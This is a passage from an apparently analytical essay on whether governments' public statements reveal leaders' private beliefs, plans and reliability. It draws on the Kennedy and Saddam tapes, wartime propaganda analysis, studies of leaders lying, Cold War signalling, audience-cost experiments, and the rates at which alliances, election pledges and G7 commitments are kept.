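Dyson and Raleigh acknowledged that Saddam may have been performing for his advisers too, in which case only a diary or something equally intimate would reveal what he thought. They also warned that a leader's worldview does not predict his actions, since he can hate another state and leave it alone out of prudence. Very few of the tapes come from 2002 and 2003, when Saddam was making the decisions that outsiders most wanted to foresee.

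### Kennedy in a quiet summer and in a crisis

Saddam did not have to win competitive elections, so he may have had less need than a democratic leader to adjust what he said. John F. Kennedy is a useful comparison because he secretly recorded many of his meetings. In *When Public Statements Reveal Private Beliefs* (2009), Jonathan Renshon coded Kennedy's official speeches and transcripts of his private discussions, both from the summer of 1962. According to Kostoulas, Renshon found the two sets of beliefs "remarkably similar".

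Marfleet (2000), in *The Operational Code of John F. Kennedy During the Cuban Missile Crisis*, used a verb-coding system to compare Kennedy's public and private statements. When the crisis began in October 1962, Kennedy was more belligerent in private than his public statements suggested.

The two results are compatible because the studies had different designs. Renshon compared Kennedy's general outlook in two settings during a fairly ordinary period. Marfleet looked for changes in Kennedy over a few days when he was choosing between an air strike, an invasion and a blockade. Kennedy's early anger mattered a great deal that week, though it would barely show in an average taken over a whole summer. If the Soviet leadership had relied on his usual public manner to judge how close he was to attacking, it would have underestimated the danger at the start.

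Kennedy's private words, which Renshon and Marfleet coded, may not have been fully private, because he knew he was being taped. Welch and Blight, in *The Eleventh Hour of the Cuban Missile Crisis*, value the tapes for their candour because almost nobody else in the room knew about them.

Kostoulas extended the comparison to Margaret Thatcher, reasoning that a female prime minister might have more reason to hide her beliefs. Only one of 16 measures differed significantly between public and private material. On that measure, Thatcher seemed to find politics a little more predictable in private. Sixteen tests at the usual threshold would produce about one such result by chance, so the beliefs she expressed in public and in private appear to match.

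Kostoulas's comparison is weak evidence because it used only nine public texts and six private ones, too few to detect anything but a large difference. The share of verbs about rewarding others was 17% in public and 38% in private, and even that gap was not statistically significant. The texts counted as private also included interviews and a memoir. Thatcher wrote the memoir the year after the Falklands War, and in it she expresses anguish, guilt and worry that were absent from her resolute public manner during the fighting. A program that counts friendly and hostile verbs could easily miss that difference.

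How much preparation goes into public speech also seems to matter. *Bill Clinton's operational code* (Schafer and Crichlow, 2000) compared Clinton's prepared speeches with his spontaneous remarks and concluded that the spontaneous remarks were the better measure of his personal leanings. Speechwriters and government departments help write a prepared address, while an answer at a press conference is closer to the speaker's own words. An outsider who wants to know what the government as a whole has agreed to might still prefer the prepared text.

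Analysts mostly use these methods on leaders whose private talk they can't obtain. Dyson (2017), for example, profiled Vladimir Putin from speeches and interviews alone, assuming that a leader's beliefs show in public speech. The results for Saddam and Kennedy give that assumption some support for general outlook, but they give much less support to using such a profile to predict what Putin will do in a particular week.

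### Wartime readers of Nazi propaganda

Before the political scientist Alexander George turned the study of leaders' beliefs into the set of questions that these coding systems try to answer, he studied wartime propaganda analysis. During the Second World War, a unit of the US Federal Communications Commission monitored German radio and press. The unit's analysts tried to infer the strategy behind the propaganda, and then the policy calculations behind the strategy (George 1956, *Prediction of Political Action by Means of Propaganda Analysis*). After the war, George could check their inferences against captured German documents.

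George published the results in *Propaganda Analysis* in 1959. A review of the book held by the CIA describes 20 case studies in which he reconstructed the analysts' reasoning and compared their conclusions with the historical record. The subjects included whether Germany would mount an offensive against Russia in 1943 and where German leaders expected an Allied second front in 1942. George also scored the wartime inferences for accuracy wherever the documents allowed it. The scores leave out inferences that no surviving document could settle, and those may have been the harder ones. He concluded that propaganda analysis can be useful for certain kinds of inference and that its techniques could be improved.

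The best-known success in the book came from British analysts, who did better than the Americans on this problem. In 1943, German propaganda was promising retaliation against Britain with a new weapon. The analysts reasoned that Nazi propagandists would not deliberately mislead their own public about Germany's power, because disappointed hopes would damage morale, and concluded that some kind of weapon existed. They also reasoned that Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, would avoid promising retaliation too long before he could deliver it. They assumed he would allow himself at most three months, and used that to estimate when German leaders expected to start. The weapons were the V-1 flying bomb and the V-2 rocket, and Germany began firing V-1s at London in June 1944.

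The analysts could learn from Goebbels's promises without believing him. They worked out how much a broken promise would damage his standing with his own public, and from this they inferred which promises he would avoid making. In terms of signalling theory, they had found a statement that would have harmed him if it were false.

The method failed over North Africa, where the Allies landed in November 1942. British analysts had been briefed to look for signs that Germany was worried about the region, but the Americans had not, and they kept searching the broadcasts for German views of a landing across the English Channel or in northern Europe. An outsider who has not thought of a policy is unlikely to notice hints of it.

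George also recognised that a government may decide not to prepare its public for a major action because doing so would reveal the plan. Surprise attacks are therefore especially hard to predict from propaganda. He thought that working out a government's objectives once an action had begun could still be valuable, sometimes more so than predicting the action.

The wartime analysts began by counting. In *Research and Propaganda Analysis Methodology*, a paper released by the CIA, Harold Graves, who helped to organise the monitoring service, recalled that he did not know how to begin until someone suggested that scientific analysts should classify and quantify. The analysts soon found that they could recognise patterns and draw inferences without counting. They looked for small changes in wording, or for differences between what Germany told one audience and what it told another. George thought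 they should have kept some counting, while his reviewer thought the real question was how best to combine the two methods.

A count over many speeches measures a speaker's usual attitude well, but a one-word change in a standard phrase gets lost as noise. A close reader may recognise that change as the first sign of a new policy, but may also see a pattern that isn't there, so a check like George's is more useful than a collection of famous successes.

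### How often leaders lie

George's British analysts assumed that a government would avoid lying to its own people about a new weapon. But in *Why Leaders Lie* (2011), the political scientist John Mearsheimer found that leaders appeared more likely to lie to their own people than to each other, particularly in democracies that fight wars of choice. He had expected to find many cases of statesmen and diplomats lying to each other, but he had to work hard to find any, and his chapter on the subject includes almost all the cases he could identify. He was especially surprised by how rarely states seemed to bluff when bargaining.

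His main examples are American. Franklin Roosevelt misrepresented a clash between the destroyer *Greer* and a German submarine in 1941 to bring the country closer to war with Germany. Lyndon Johnson lied about events in the Gulf of Tonkin in 1964 to win congressional support for war against North Vietnam. Before invading Iraq in 2003, members of George W. Bush's administration claimed to be certain that Saddam possessed banned weapons, but his denials were true. After deciding on war, they also said they were still open to a peaceful outcome.

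The V-weapon promises and the lies in Mearsheimer's cases were all meant for a domestic audience, but they differed in whether exposure would come too late to matter. Germans would notice within months if the promised retaliation never came, and Goebbels would lose their trust. Roosevelt used the *Greer* clash to announce in September 1941 that American ships would shoot on sight. A Navy report showing that the destroyer had been tracking the submarine became public only the next month, after the policy was in place. Mearsheimer adds that publics seldom punish a lie about foreign policy if the policy succeeds. The prospect of exposure may therefore not deter a leader who expects the policy to succeed, which is a problem for theories that fear of voters keeps leaders honest.

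In all three cases the leader exaggerated a threat. The United States Studies Centre's *What Lies Beneath*, a review of the book, notes that each was trying to win support at home for a hard line abroad. A warning about a catastrophic danger deserves the same scrutiny if it comes with a request for money, weapons or new powers, though it may still be true. Roosevelt misled Americans about the *Greer*, but Nazi Germany was as dangerous as he believed.

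Mearsheimer based his claim that states rarely lie to each other on cases that illustrate his argument, rather than on a sample of statements that he checked one by one. He says that he did not test his claims systematically and hoped that others would. Lies to the public may also be easier to find than lies between states, because journalists and opposition politicians have good reason to expose them, while a government that catches a rival lying may keep quiet to protect its source.

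Mearsheimer defines a lie as a statement that the speaker knows or suspects to be false and hopes others will believe, or an arrangement of true facts meant to imply something false. He treats spinning, which means stressing convenient facts, and concealment as separate from lying, and considers both pervasive. Even if governments hardly ever lie to one another, a foreign listener may hear only true statements and still know nothing about the programme that matters.

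### Outlook and plans

Together, these studies suggest that public speech reveals a good deal about a leader's general outlook, including whom the leader regards as an enemy and whether the leader thinks cooperation works. Specific plans are much easier to hide, because the leader need only leave out one fact. To hide his outlook, Saddam would have had to keep up a false tone through hundreds of thousands of words, many of them unscripted.

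Kennedy's tapes show how much a government's public account can differ from its private record. For years the public believed that Kennedy had ended the Cuban missile crisis by accepting a conciliatory letter from Khrushchev and ignoring a second, tougher one demanding that the United States remove its missiles from Turkey. Admirers called this the Trollope ploy. An essay at History News Network argues from the tapes that the ploy never happened, and that the story was invented to conceal the real agreement, under which the United States would remove the missiles.

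Kennedy's circle did more than keep quiet. After the Cuban missile crisis, the *Saturday Evening Post* ran an article that portrayed Adlai Stevenson, the American ambassador to the United Nations, as an appeaser who had wanted to trade missiles. According to later accounts cited in *Foreign Policy*'s *How JFK Sacrificed Adlai Stevenson* (2022), Kennedy had conferred with the reporters as they wrote it. He then wrote to Stevenson regretting the "unfortunate fuss" but did not apologize. The *Foreign Policy* article argues that a generation of American policymakers learned the wrong lesson from the crisis and so relied too much on force and too little on negotiation.

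Within two weeks, Kennedy went from being more belligerent in private than in public to being more willing to compromise in private than in public. An outsider therefore can't correct for secrecy by assuming that governments are always worse than they sound. A leader may hide a concession to avoid looking weak at home, and some governments that sound unwilling to limit a danger may already be negotiating over it.

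The other American tapes fit the pattern, although they are a less direct test of it. Richard Nixon's recordings revealed a specific act, his part in covering up the Watergate break-in. Few Western leaders are known to have taped themselves since, so nobody is likely to have comparable evidence about current leaders.

The comparison between outlook and plans is also a little unfair. Researchers measured outlook by averaging everything a leader said, whereas most of the evidence about plans comes from deceptions that later became notorious. Nobody has counted how many of a leader's decisions, including routine ones, were truthfully announced beforehand. Governments carry out many plans as announced, but these get little attention. The V-weapon case shows that a government can reveal even secret military plans in public when it wants credit for them in advance. A safer conclusion is that public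 statements reveal plans when the speaker gains from preparing an audience, but often fail to when the speaker gains from surprise or from denying a compromise.

None of these studies measures what leaders believe about existential risk. The missile crisis comes closest, because the people on the tapes were discussing steps that could have led to nuclear war. The Arms Control Association's *Reconsidering the Perilous Cuban Missile Crisis 50 Years Later* recounts that Kennedy, in his televised speech of 22 October 1962, implied that the Soviet missiles were overturning the nuclear balance and putting the United States in imminent military peril. He gave the public this warning confidently, but his own advisers disagreed about the balance. On tape six days earlier, the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had told Kennedy that he thought the missiles did not change it at all, though the military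 chiefs thought they changed it substantially.

Marfleet's coding can't detect that kind of gap because it measures hostility and control, not how likely a speaker thinks a catastrophe is. A leader who promises to cut warheads gets the same friendly score whether the motive is fear of human extinction or the cost of maintaining the warheads. To identify the motive, a researcher would need private records in which officials discuss the danger itself, and would have to work out from them how likely each official thought it was.

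## How governments and test subjects read other states' signals

The tapes of Kennedy and Saddam show what leaders thought while making public statements, and other archives show how officials in rival governments read such statements. These officials also had information from diplomats, spies and analysts. The weight they gave public statements is therefore informative, even though some of the most confident officials were badly wrong.

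### Soviet threats over Berlin

Between 1958 and 1963 the Soviet Union tried to force the United States, Britain and France out of West Berlin, more than 100 miles inside East Germany. In November 1958 Khrushchev gave them six months to leave. He dropped the deadline by the following May, then issued a second ultimatum in June 1961. Throughout, American officials had to judge whether he would use force. Katagiri and Min measured which kinds of Soviet signal changed the officials' assessments in *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals* (2018).

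Under the usual theory of audience costs, public threats should have counted at least as much as military actions, and private threats should have counted least. Katagiri and Min expected actions to count most and public threats least because officials have so much to read, a factor the theory leaves out. Only 13 of 172 National Security Council meetings between 1958 and Kennedy's death explicitly discussed Germany or Berlin.

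They collected more than 18,000 documents. For private Soviet statements, they used nearly 4,000 State Department records, mostly cables from American diplomats in Bonn, Moscow and Berlin. For public statements, they used about 10,700 broadcasts and press releases translated by a CIA monitoring service. For actions, they searched the *New York Times* and found 91 hostile events, including the building of the Berlin Wall, seven nuclear or missile tests and 81 cases in which Soviet or East German forces held up military convoys and other transport. They used about 3,700 White House papers to see how the president's circle interpreted these statements and actions.

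Katagiri and Min then split the documents into 300-word passages and read about 1,900 of them. They marked whether each Soviet passage expressed a willingness to use force over Berlin, and whether each White House passage showed concern about it. They also counted implicit threats, such as a 1962 Soviet message that there could be "no two opinions" about East Germany's ownership of the land and airspace. A computer program learned which words went with which label and estimated the probability that each remaining passage fit the label. This gave weekly counts of threats and of White House documents expressing concern. The White House count averaged about 2.5.

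The table shows the estimated effect of one additional signal, counting only statements by high-ranking Soviet officials. The model controls for concern in the previous seven weeks, elections, other disputes between the superpowers and the change of president. The last column shows how many signals would produce one extra White House document, based on the long-run effect.

| Signal | Immediate rise in concern | Long-run rise | Signals per extra document |
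|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile action | 4.5% | 11.6% | 3.5 |
| Private threat | 2.1% | 5.4% | 7.5 |
| Public threat | 1.1% | 2.8% | 14 |

All of these effects are small, and the one for public threats is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The order matches what Katagiri and Min predicted, but it is less certain than it looks in the table, because the margins of error in this version of the model are wide enough that private threats might have mattered no more than public ones, and actions no more than private threats. The order is clearer when the model includes statements by Soviet sources of every rank, but that version includes many statements that no senior American would have read.

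Katagiri and Min argue that actions influenced officials most because they were rare and conspicuous, so they reached people who had no time to study Soviet speeches. This explanation fits better than the standard one, which is that actions require more sacrifice than statements. Most of the 91 events were delays to convoys, which required very little sacrifice from the Soviet Union.

Private messages had another advantage: they had only one audience. A public speech also has to satisfy allies, party members and voters, so a government's public statements are less consistent. Katagiri and Min tested this by comparing how widely the threat scores varied. The variance was 0.029 for public statements by senior officials and 0.019 for private ones, and public statements still varied more during the worst months of 1961. Kennedy saw the same advantage. After Khrushchev proposed a secret correspondence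 in September 1961, Kennedy replied in October that their letters could be "free from the polemics of the 'cold war' debate".

Governments can badly misread a public signal, even when it is an alarming action. During the Yom Kippur War in 1973, Richard Nixon's administration put American forces worldwide on high alert to show the Soviet Union its resolve. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, had no intention of fighting and was baffled. Many of his colleagues concluded that Nixon wanted to distract Americans from Watergate. They mistook the alert's intended audience because it could plausibly have been aimed at either the Soviets or the American public.

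These findings don't show that private messages are more honest. Katagiri and Min call them more precise because they varied less, and a government that told the same lie in every meeting would score as very precise. American diplomats also chose what to cable home from these private exchanges, whereas the monitoring service recorded Soviet public broadcasts in bulk, so some of the extra clarity may have come from the diplomats' choices.

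Leaders often treat private messages as more truthful than public statements. In the Kremlin in May 1972, Nixon told Brezhnev to rely on what he said privately and not on "what anyone else tells him". Framel (2023), in *Assessing Credibility*, a master's thesis that quotes this exchange, found that Kennedy and Khrushchev also gave some credence to private messages during the Cuban missile crisis, although both knew the other might bluff. But Nixon would have had good reason to say the same thing if he had meant to deceive Brezhnev, so his assurance alone could not show that the private channel was reliable.

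### What leaders and intelligence services looked at

The Berlin study treats the White House as a single reader. In a 2013 article, Yarhi-Milo instead compared how leaders and intelligence services judged the long-term intentions of Nazi Germany in the 1930s and of the Soviet Union during Jimmy Carter's presidency and Ronald Reagan's second term. She drew on more than 30,000 archival documents and on interviews.

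She tested two standard accounts of how observers should judge a rival. Under the first, they should watch for costly behaviour, such as invading a country, withdrawing from one or signing a binding treaty. Under the second, they should watch the size of the rival's armed forces. Her own account, the "selective attention" thesis, is that people notice what they are already inclined or equipped to notice. Leaders favour evidence that is vivid or fits their existing theories, even if it cost the sender nothing, while intelligence services favour what they know how to count, mostly weapons.

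In February 1978 Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, sent Carter a table that sorted Soviet behaviour into benign, neutral and malignant. The table did not mention Soviet military capabilities, although American officials agreed that these were growing. Brzezinski had taken office more suspicious of Moscow than his colleagues, and he soon read Soviet involvement in Ethiopia as part of a larger design. Cyrus Vance, the secretary of state, saw the same events as opportunism.

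After Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, Carter said the invasion had changed his opinion of Soviet goals more dramatically than anything else in his time in office. An invasion is an extremely costly signal, so his reaction seems to support the first standard account. But Vance saw the invasion as an aberration with mainly defensive motives, and he did not change his mind. Yarhi-Milo attributes part of the difference to Carter's summit with Brezhnev six months earlier. Carter had told Congress after the summit that he and Brezhnev understood each other better "as leaders and as men", and he took the invasion, and Brezhnev's excuse for it, as a personal betrayal.

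American intelligence estimates from the same years relied on different evidence, mainly the balance of forces. Analysts used it to argue about whether the Soviet Union was expansionist or merely opportunistic. Agencies expected aggression if they thought Moscow was confident in its military strength, and restraint if they thought it was weaker. Yarhi-Milo points out that this reasoning could be circular, because analysts used assumptions about Soviet intentions to project how many weapons the Soviet Union would build, then used those projections to judge its intentions.

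The British case gives the most reason to doubt that private contact reveals the truth. Neville Chamberlain, the prime minister, met Adolf Hitler three times in September 1938, during the crisis over the Sudetenland, the largely German-speaking part of Czechoslovakia. He came away thinking that Hitler was "a man who could be relied upon when he had given his word". Some of his ministers thought Hitler's record of broken promises was better evidence than Chamberlain's impression. On 9 March 1939, Nevile Henderson, the ambassador in Berlin, still expected Hitler to keep his word, and German troops occupied Prague six days later.

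Sir Robert Vansittart, the senior official at the Foreign Office, had reached the opposite conclusion by the middle of 1934. He drew on Germany's past conduct, Hitler's writings, and the daily stream of German speeches, broadcasts and teaching. He urged his colleagues to "listen to the Germans themselves". In this case, what German leaders said publicly was a far better guide than what Hitler told Chamberlain in confidence. Hitler's speeches were preparing Germans for expansion, and he could not easily have done that while hiding it. His assurances to Chamberlain only had to keep Britain out of the way. An outsider comparing two statements should ask what each was for, because secrecy alone doesn't show which to believe.

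Counting weapons was no more reliable. In late 1937, Britain's Chiefs of Staff thought the German army would probably not consider itself strong enough for a land offensive before 1939 or 1940, which was about right. But in April 1938 they estimated that Germany would not be ready for war before January 1942.

The pattern of errors reversed under Reagan. He met Mikhail Gorbachev at four summits, liked him, and said that this affected his view of Soviet intentions. Small favours also impressed him. After he privately gave Gorbachev lists of people who wanted to leave the Soviet Union, some of them began to receive exit permits. Larger Soviet actions mattered too, but they did not persuade everyone. Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary until 1987, never accepted that Soviet aims had changed. American intelligence estimates treated Gorbachev's initiatives as tactics until mid-1989, about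 a year after Reagan and his secretary of state had changed their minds.

Yarhi-Milo deliberately does not ask which observers were right, because that would mean establishing what Hitler and the Soviet leaders really intended. But few historians would say that Chamberlain read Hitler correctly in 1938, and Reagan's view of Gorbachev has held up better than Weinberger's. Both Chamberlain and Reagan trusted a strong personal impression, and Chamberlain's misled him, so the strength of Reagan's can't have been what made it accurate. Reagan also checked his impression against Gorbachev's conduct and found that the two agreed, whereas Chamberlain discounted Hitler's conduct.

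Her three cases all involve Western democracies judging dictatorships, since other governments' archives are less open. They show that the same invasion or treaty can mean different things to different observers. In Bayesian terms, Vance and Brzezinski started from different odds and also assigned different likelihood ratios to the same event.

### Whether voters punish empty threats

Archives can show that a public threat failed to impress anyone, but not whether it constrained the leader who made it. Audience costs are hard to observe because, if the prospect of punishment works, leaders keep their word and nobody gets punished. Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, avoided this problem by presenting test subjects with a hypothetical crisis.

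Tomz told more than a thousand American adults about a country that had sent its army to take over a neighbour. In one version the president stayed out. In another the president threatened to push the invader back and then did nothing. The invader succeeded in both versions, so any difference in approval had to come from the broken threat. Disapproval was about 16 percentage points higher when the president had made the threat. This extra disapproval appeared under a wide range of conditions, and grew as the president escalated further before backing down.

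Even a 16-point loss of approval for backing down doesn't necessarily make a threat credible. Trager, in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, objected that Tomz had not compared the political damage from backing down with the damage from going to war. Suppose backing down would lose a president 16 points of approval and an unpopular war would lose 25. The president would still back down, and a rival who understood American politics would know it. The threat would commit the president to fighting only if war would lose fewer than 16 points. Trager's study therefore used two large survey experiments that measured approval after every outcome of a crisis, including war.

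Studies of historical crises have found little evidence that the mechanism operates outside surveys. In 2012 the historian Marc Trachtenberg examined a dozen great-power crises in which audience costs might have mattered and found little evidence that they were crucial in any. In *The Cost of Empty Threats* (2011), Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard found hardly any trace of them in crises since 1945. They argued that the public cares more about whether a policy is good than about whether it matches what the leader said earlier, and that authoritarian governments, which are often the targets of such threats, don't think about democratic politics in the way the theory requires.

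Vietnam should be a favourable case for the theory, because American presidents publicly staked so much on it. *Audience Costs and the Vietnam War* (McAllister, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2014) examines two of them. Trachtenberg argued that Kennedy, despite his strong rhetoric, did not think he had to save South Vietnam whatever it took. Bronwyn Lewis argued that Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger sounded determined to preserve South Vietnam but sought only a "decent interval" before it fell. If so, a reader of their speeches would have badly overestimated what they were prepared to do.

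The political scientist Richard Betts, commenting on both essays, was only "half convinced". He thought they blurred the difference between planning to withdraw without victory and planning to accept defeat. The historian Fredrik Logevall thought domestic politics constrained Kennedy but left him some room to choose. Their doubts matter because the claim about Kennedy depends on what he would have done after the next election, and he died before it took place.

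Defenders of the theory reply that the evidence is missing because leaders avoid making commitments they might have to break. If only ten of 100 leaders in a crisis are willing to fight, and all 100 fear that voters would punish a broken vow, the ten make public vows and keep them, while the other 90 stay vague. A historian looking for leaders punished over broken vows would find none, even though fear of punishment had shaped what all 100 said.

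The reply is logically sound, but it makes the theory very hard to refute, since leaders would also go unpunished if voters did not care. Snyder and Borghard accept part of the reply. They also found that leaders consider unambiguous threats imprudent and seldom make them, but they conclude that the mechanism therefore has few chances to operate.

Both sides lead an outsider reading official statements to much the same practice, which is to give specific commitments more weight than vague declarations. A vague declaration of resolve or concern doesn't oblige anyone to act, and it may be vague on purpose. Commitments that name an act, a date and a condition are rarer, and a leader who makes one could easily have been vague instead. Finding out how much more often leaders keep specific commitments would require checking the record of past ones.

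### Who believes a reassuring signal

Nearly all of this evidence concerns threats. Katagiri and Min coded Soviet willingness to use force, so their data could record a conciliatory Soviet offer only as the absence of a threat. The president in Tomz's experiment threatened war. There is less experimental evidence on promises of restraint.

In *Backing Out or Backing In?*, Levy, McKoy and colleagues (2015) reasoned that if voters punish inconsistency, they should also punish a leader who promises to stay out of a conflict and then goes in. Their survey experiment, modelled on Tomz's, found such a penalty, though a smaller one than for an empty threat. This gives states some reason to trust promises of restraint, and it qualifies Yoder's argument that voters have little reason to enforce them. But sending soldiers abroad is highly visible, whereas a government that quietly resumed work on a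 banned weapon might face no penalty because nobody would know.

Experiments suggest that receivers may not believe a signal even when the sender has paid to send it. Kai Quek, a political scientist in Hong Kong, ran a bargaining experiment in which players could spend money to show their resolve, and reported a gap between senders and receivers. Katagiri and Min cite it as evidence that receivers do not always take a signal as the sender meant it. Quek's later paper, *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, adds two kinds of cost to the familiar pair of sunk costs and tied hands. The sender commits to paying the first in instalments, whatever happens later, and pays the second at once but can partly recover it by following through. Instalments seem well suited to reassurance. A government that agrees to host inspectors for twenty years bears the cost every year, and a rival can see whether the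 inspectors are still there.

In the reassurance experiment by Yoder and Haynes, cooperation was much rarer than the theory predicts, which makes a failure to cooperate weaker evidence of hostility. Suppose, with invented figures, that 40% of benign players and 10% of hostile ones open by cooperating. An observer who starts with a 30% belief that the other player is benign should move to 63% after seeing cooperation. After seeing none, the observer should drop only to 22%, because most benign players also held back. In the pure theory, either observation would have made the observer certain of the other player's type.

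In *The Price of Peace* (2020), Joshua Kertzer, Brian Rathbun and Nina Srinivasan Rathbun examined how far observers' existing views affect how they read a costly reassurance. They ran two survey experiments with members of the American public on the 2015 agreement under which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme. The people who needed reassurance least were the most likely to revise their beliefs, so costly signals drove opinions further apart.

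Part of such a pattern could appear without any bias. Suppose two observers both think a willing government is three times as likely as an unwilling one to make a certain concession. One starts out 60% confident that the government is willing, and the other 10%. After the concession, Bayes' rule raises the first to 82% and the second to 25%, so the trusting observer moves further and the gap between them grows from 50 points to 57. But the sceptic should still move. A sceptic who stays at 10% is assuming that an unwilling government would have been just as likely to make the concession.

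An observer who believes that a rival is patient and cunning can reasonably discount even a generous concession, because such a rival would offer one as a trick. But the observer can then explain away every later concession in the same way. Weinberger wrote in 1990 that Gorbachev had given Reagan the missile treaty he wanted and had withdrawn from Afghanistan, but that neither act meant the Soviet Union had given up its "long-term aggressive designs". An observer can test this kind of view by asking, before the next concession, what a sincere government could do that an insincere one would not. If the observer can't name anything, they are no longer treating the rival's conduct as evidence.

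Survey respondents and students are poor stand-ins for a cabinet in most ways. They have no intelligence reports, no career at stake and only a few minutes to think. Ministers also argue with one another, which might correct individual errors. Yet the archives show experienced officials behaving rather like the respondents in the Iran study. Vance and Weinberger had years of access to secret information, and each left office with the same view of the Soviet Union he had held when he entered. A government that wants to reassure a rival therefore has to consider who will read the signal. A concession may change a wavering president's mind but not that of the defence secretary, who may have to approve any concession in return.

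## How often governments keep public commitments

Researchers can check judgements like those of Vance and Weinberger, which rested on a handful of events, by counting. They list every promise of a certain kind, look up what each government did afterwards, and calculate the share that governments kept. This share, called a base rate, gives an outsider a starting estimate for the next promise of the same kind. Political scientists have calculated base rates for alliances, election manifestos and summit communiqués that range from 14% to 96%, and much of the variation comes from what they chose to count.

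### Allies in wartime

A promise to defend an ally is hard to keep, and everyone can see when a state is called on to keep it. Two studies in the 1980s measured only whether states joined their allies' wars, and found that they did so in 27% and 23% of cases. Leeds, Long and Mitchell (2000), in *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability*, objected that many treaties don't require states to join every war an ally fights. Some commit a state only to stay neutral, and others apply only to certain enemies. For example, the United States and Pakistan had both signed the Southeast Asia Treaty, but the United States had no duty under it to help Pakistan fight India in 1971, because the American obligation covered only communist aggression.

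Leeds and her colleagues compared what states did in wars with what they had promised their allies. A state kept its commitment if it fought beside its partner or stayed neutral, whichever it had promised. It broke the commitment if it stayed out after promising to help, or if it fought against its partner. By this rule, states kept their alliance commitments 74.5% of the time in wars between 1816 and 1945.

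In 2018, Berkemeier and Fuhrmann extended the count of alliance commitments to 2003, and the share that were kept fell to 50%. *Measuring alliance reliability*, Storm's 2023 review for the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, gives their figure for defence pacts alone as 41%. Storm's numbers imply that allies kept 36 of 59 defence pact commitments before 1945 (61%) but only 6 of 43 afterwards (14%). In the same data, the United States has kept no alliance commitments since 1945.

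Storm finds that last result hard to believe, since most American alliances have lasted, and blames the coding rule. A state counts as having joined a war only if it sends at least 1,000 troops or loses at least 100 people in battle. In 1958, when Chinese artillery shelled islands held by Taiwan, the American navy reinforced the area and escorted supply ships, and the islands held out. This appears in the data as a broken promise because the United States did not enter the fighting, though the treaty required it only to "act to meet the common danger", in line with its constitution. The United States had also promised to defend both El Salvador and Honduras, so when they went to war in 1969, it could not have helped either without fighting an ally.

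The data also cover only alliances that were tested by war. Just 19% of the defence alliances in force after 1945 faced a war that met the definition, compared with 53% before. If attackers prefer victims whose allies look unreliable, the tested alliances will be less reliable than average. In a hypothetical set of 100 alliances, 80 are solid and would hold 90% of the time, while 20 are weak and would hold 20% of the time. If attackers test four of the solid alliances and ten of the weak ones, about 40% of the tested alliances would be expected to hold, although the average for all 100 is 76%. NATO has never faced a test that meets the definition. Its members invoked their mutual defence clause after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but the data exclude that case because the attackers were not a state.

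The most recent estimate, in *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?* (Chiba, Johnson and Leeds, 2025), is more favourable. They rebuilt the data with several coding rules and concluded that states fulfilled about two-thirds of the alliances invoked by war over two hundred years. They too found lower reliability after 1945, mainly in alliances with many members, but attributed this to a small number of closely related cases. A few linked failures can greatly lower the rate in a small sample. If 20 of the 37 broken pacts in the earlier data had come from a single long conflict, excluding them would raise the post-war rate from 14% to 26%, which is still low, so related cases may not explain the whole fall.

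*Why Democracies Aren't More Reliable Alliance Partners*, an article from IGCC, a University of California research institute, reports that a state's reliability as an ally depends on its strategic situation and its opportunities to renege. Fearon's theory of audience costs implies instead that democracies should be more dependable. If the article is right, an outsider may learn more from how easily a government could get out of a promise than from whether it holds elections.

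### Election pledges

*The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges* (Thomson, Royed and colleagues, 2017) tracked more than 20,000 election pledges from 57 campaigns in 12 countries (the United States and 11 parliamentary systems in Europe and North America). It counted a statement as a pledge only if someone could later check whether it had been fulfilled, so "We support fair treatment for all" did not qualify, however firmly a party said it.

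In a slightly smaller manuscript version, Thomson, Royed and colleagues (2016) gave the counts behind their percentages. Parties that went on to govern kept 5,044 of their 8,547 pledges (59%) at least partly. British parties, which governed alone with parliamentary majorities, kept 86%. Coalition parties kept fewer, but did better if they held the prime minister's office. A coalition party may make a promise sincerely and then break it because it lost the argument in cabinet.

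These rates are higher than most voters would guess. In 31 of 33 countries in an international survey, more people disagreed than agreed that members of parliament try to keep their promises. But a pledge can be fulfilled without the promise having made any difference. In Germany, 45% of the pledges made by parties that ended up in opposition were also at least partly fulfilled, because other parties wanted the same things or because any government would have done them.

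Governing parties also kept promises more often when doing so required no change. They kept 89% of their 755 pledges to leave something as it was, while the rate for their other pledges works out at 56%. By analogy, a government is more likely to keep a promise to continue not doing something than a promise to stop doing something.

Researchers disagreed more about which statements were pledges than about whether parties had kept them. When seven researchers judged whether the same 40 pledges had been kept, each pair agreed 93% of the time on average, compared with 74% when nine researchers picked out the pledges in a single Canadian manifesto. Pledges would probably be even harder to identify in official statements on catastrophic risk, which governments often word loosely on purpose.

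### Summit promises

The leaders of the Group of Seven (G7), seven large, rich democracies, meet every year and issue long lists of commitments. A volunteer research group at the University of Toronto has graded their compliance since 1996. For its latest report, *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026), analysts chose 20 of the 2025 summit's 148 commitments and graded the seven countries and the European Union on each, using public evidence of what they did in the following year. The average score was 80%, down from between 90% and 96% for the previous four summits.

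The 80% depends on giving half marks for partial compliance, which includes work still in progress. Of the 160 grades, 106 were for full compliance, 45 for partial compliance and nine for failure. Counting only full compliance would give 66%. Counting anything at least partly done, as the election researchers did, would give 94%. The gap between the G7's score and the 59% for election pledges is therefore larger than it looks, and much of it must be due to differences in the promises.

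Some of the G7's promises are hard to break. One of the 20, to "reiterate our commitment to peace and stability in the Middle East", scored 81%. The election researchers would have excluded it as rhetoric. The lowest score, 31%, went to a promise to draw up a roadmap for trade in critical minerals, with a minimum set of standards. That was one of the few commitments to produce a specific document that others could examine. In *G7 France*, a briefing book for the 2026 summit, Dobson found that high compliance on development consistently came from low-cost actions directly within leaders' control.

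The climate chapter of *G7 France* gives an average score of 74% for 103 climate commitments, slightly below the all-time average of 78% for all subjects. For AI, the G7 Research Group reports 92% since 2018. But the AI commitments it graded from the 2025 summit included helping small companies adopt the technology and using it in energy systems, and governments had commercial reasons to do both. A high score for promoting AI is weak evidence that the same governments would keep a promise to limit it.

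### What treaties change

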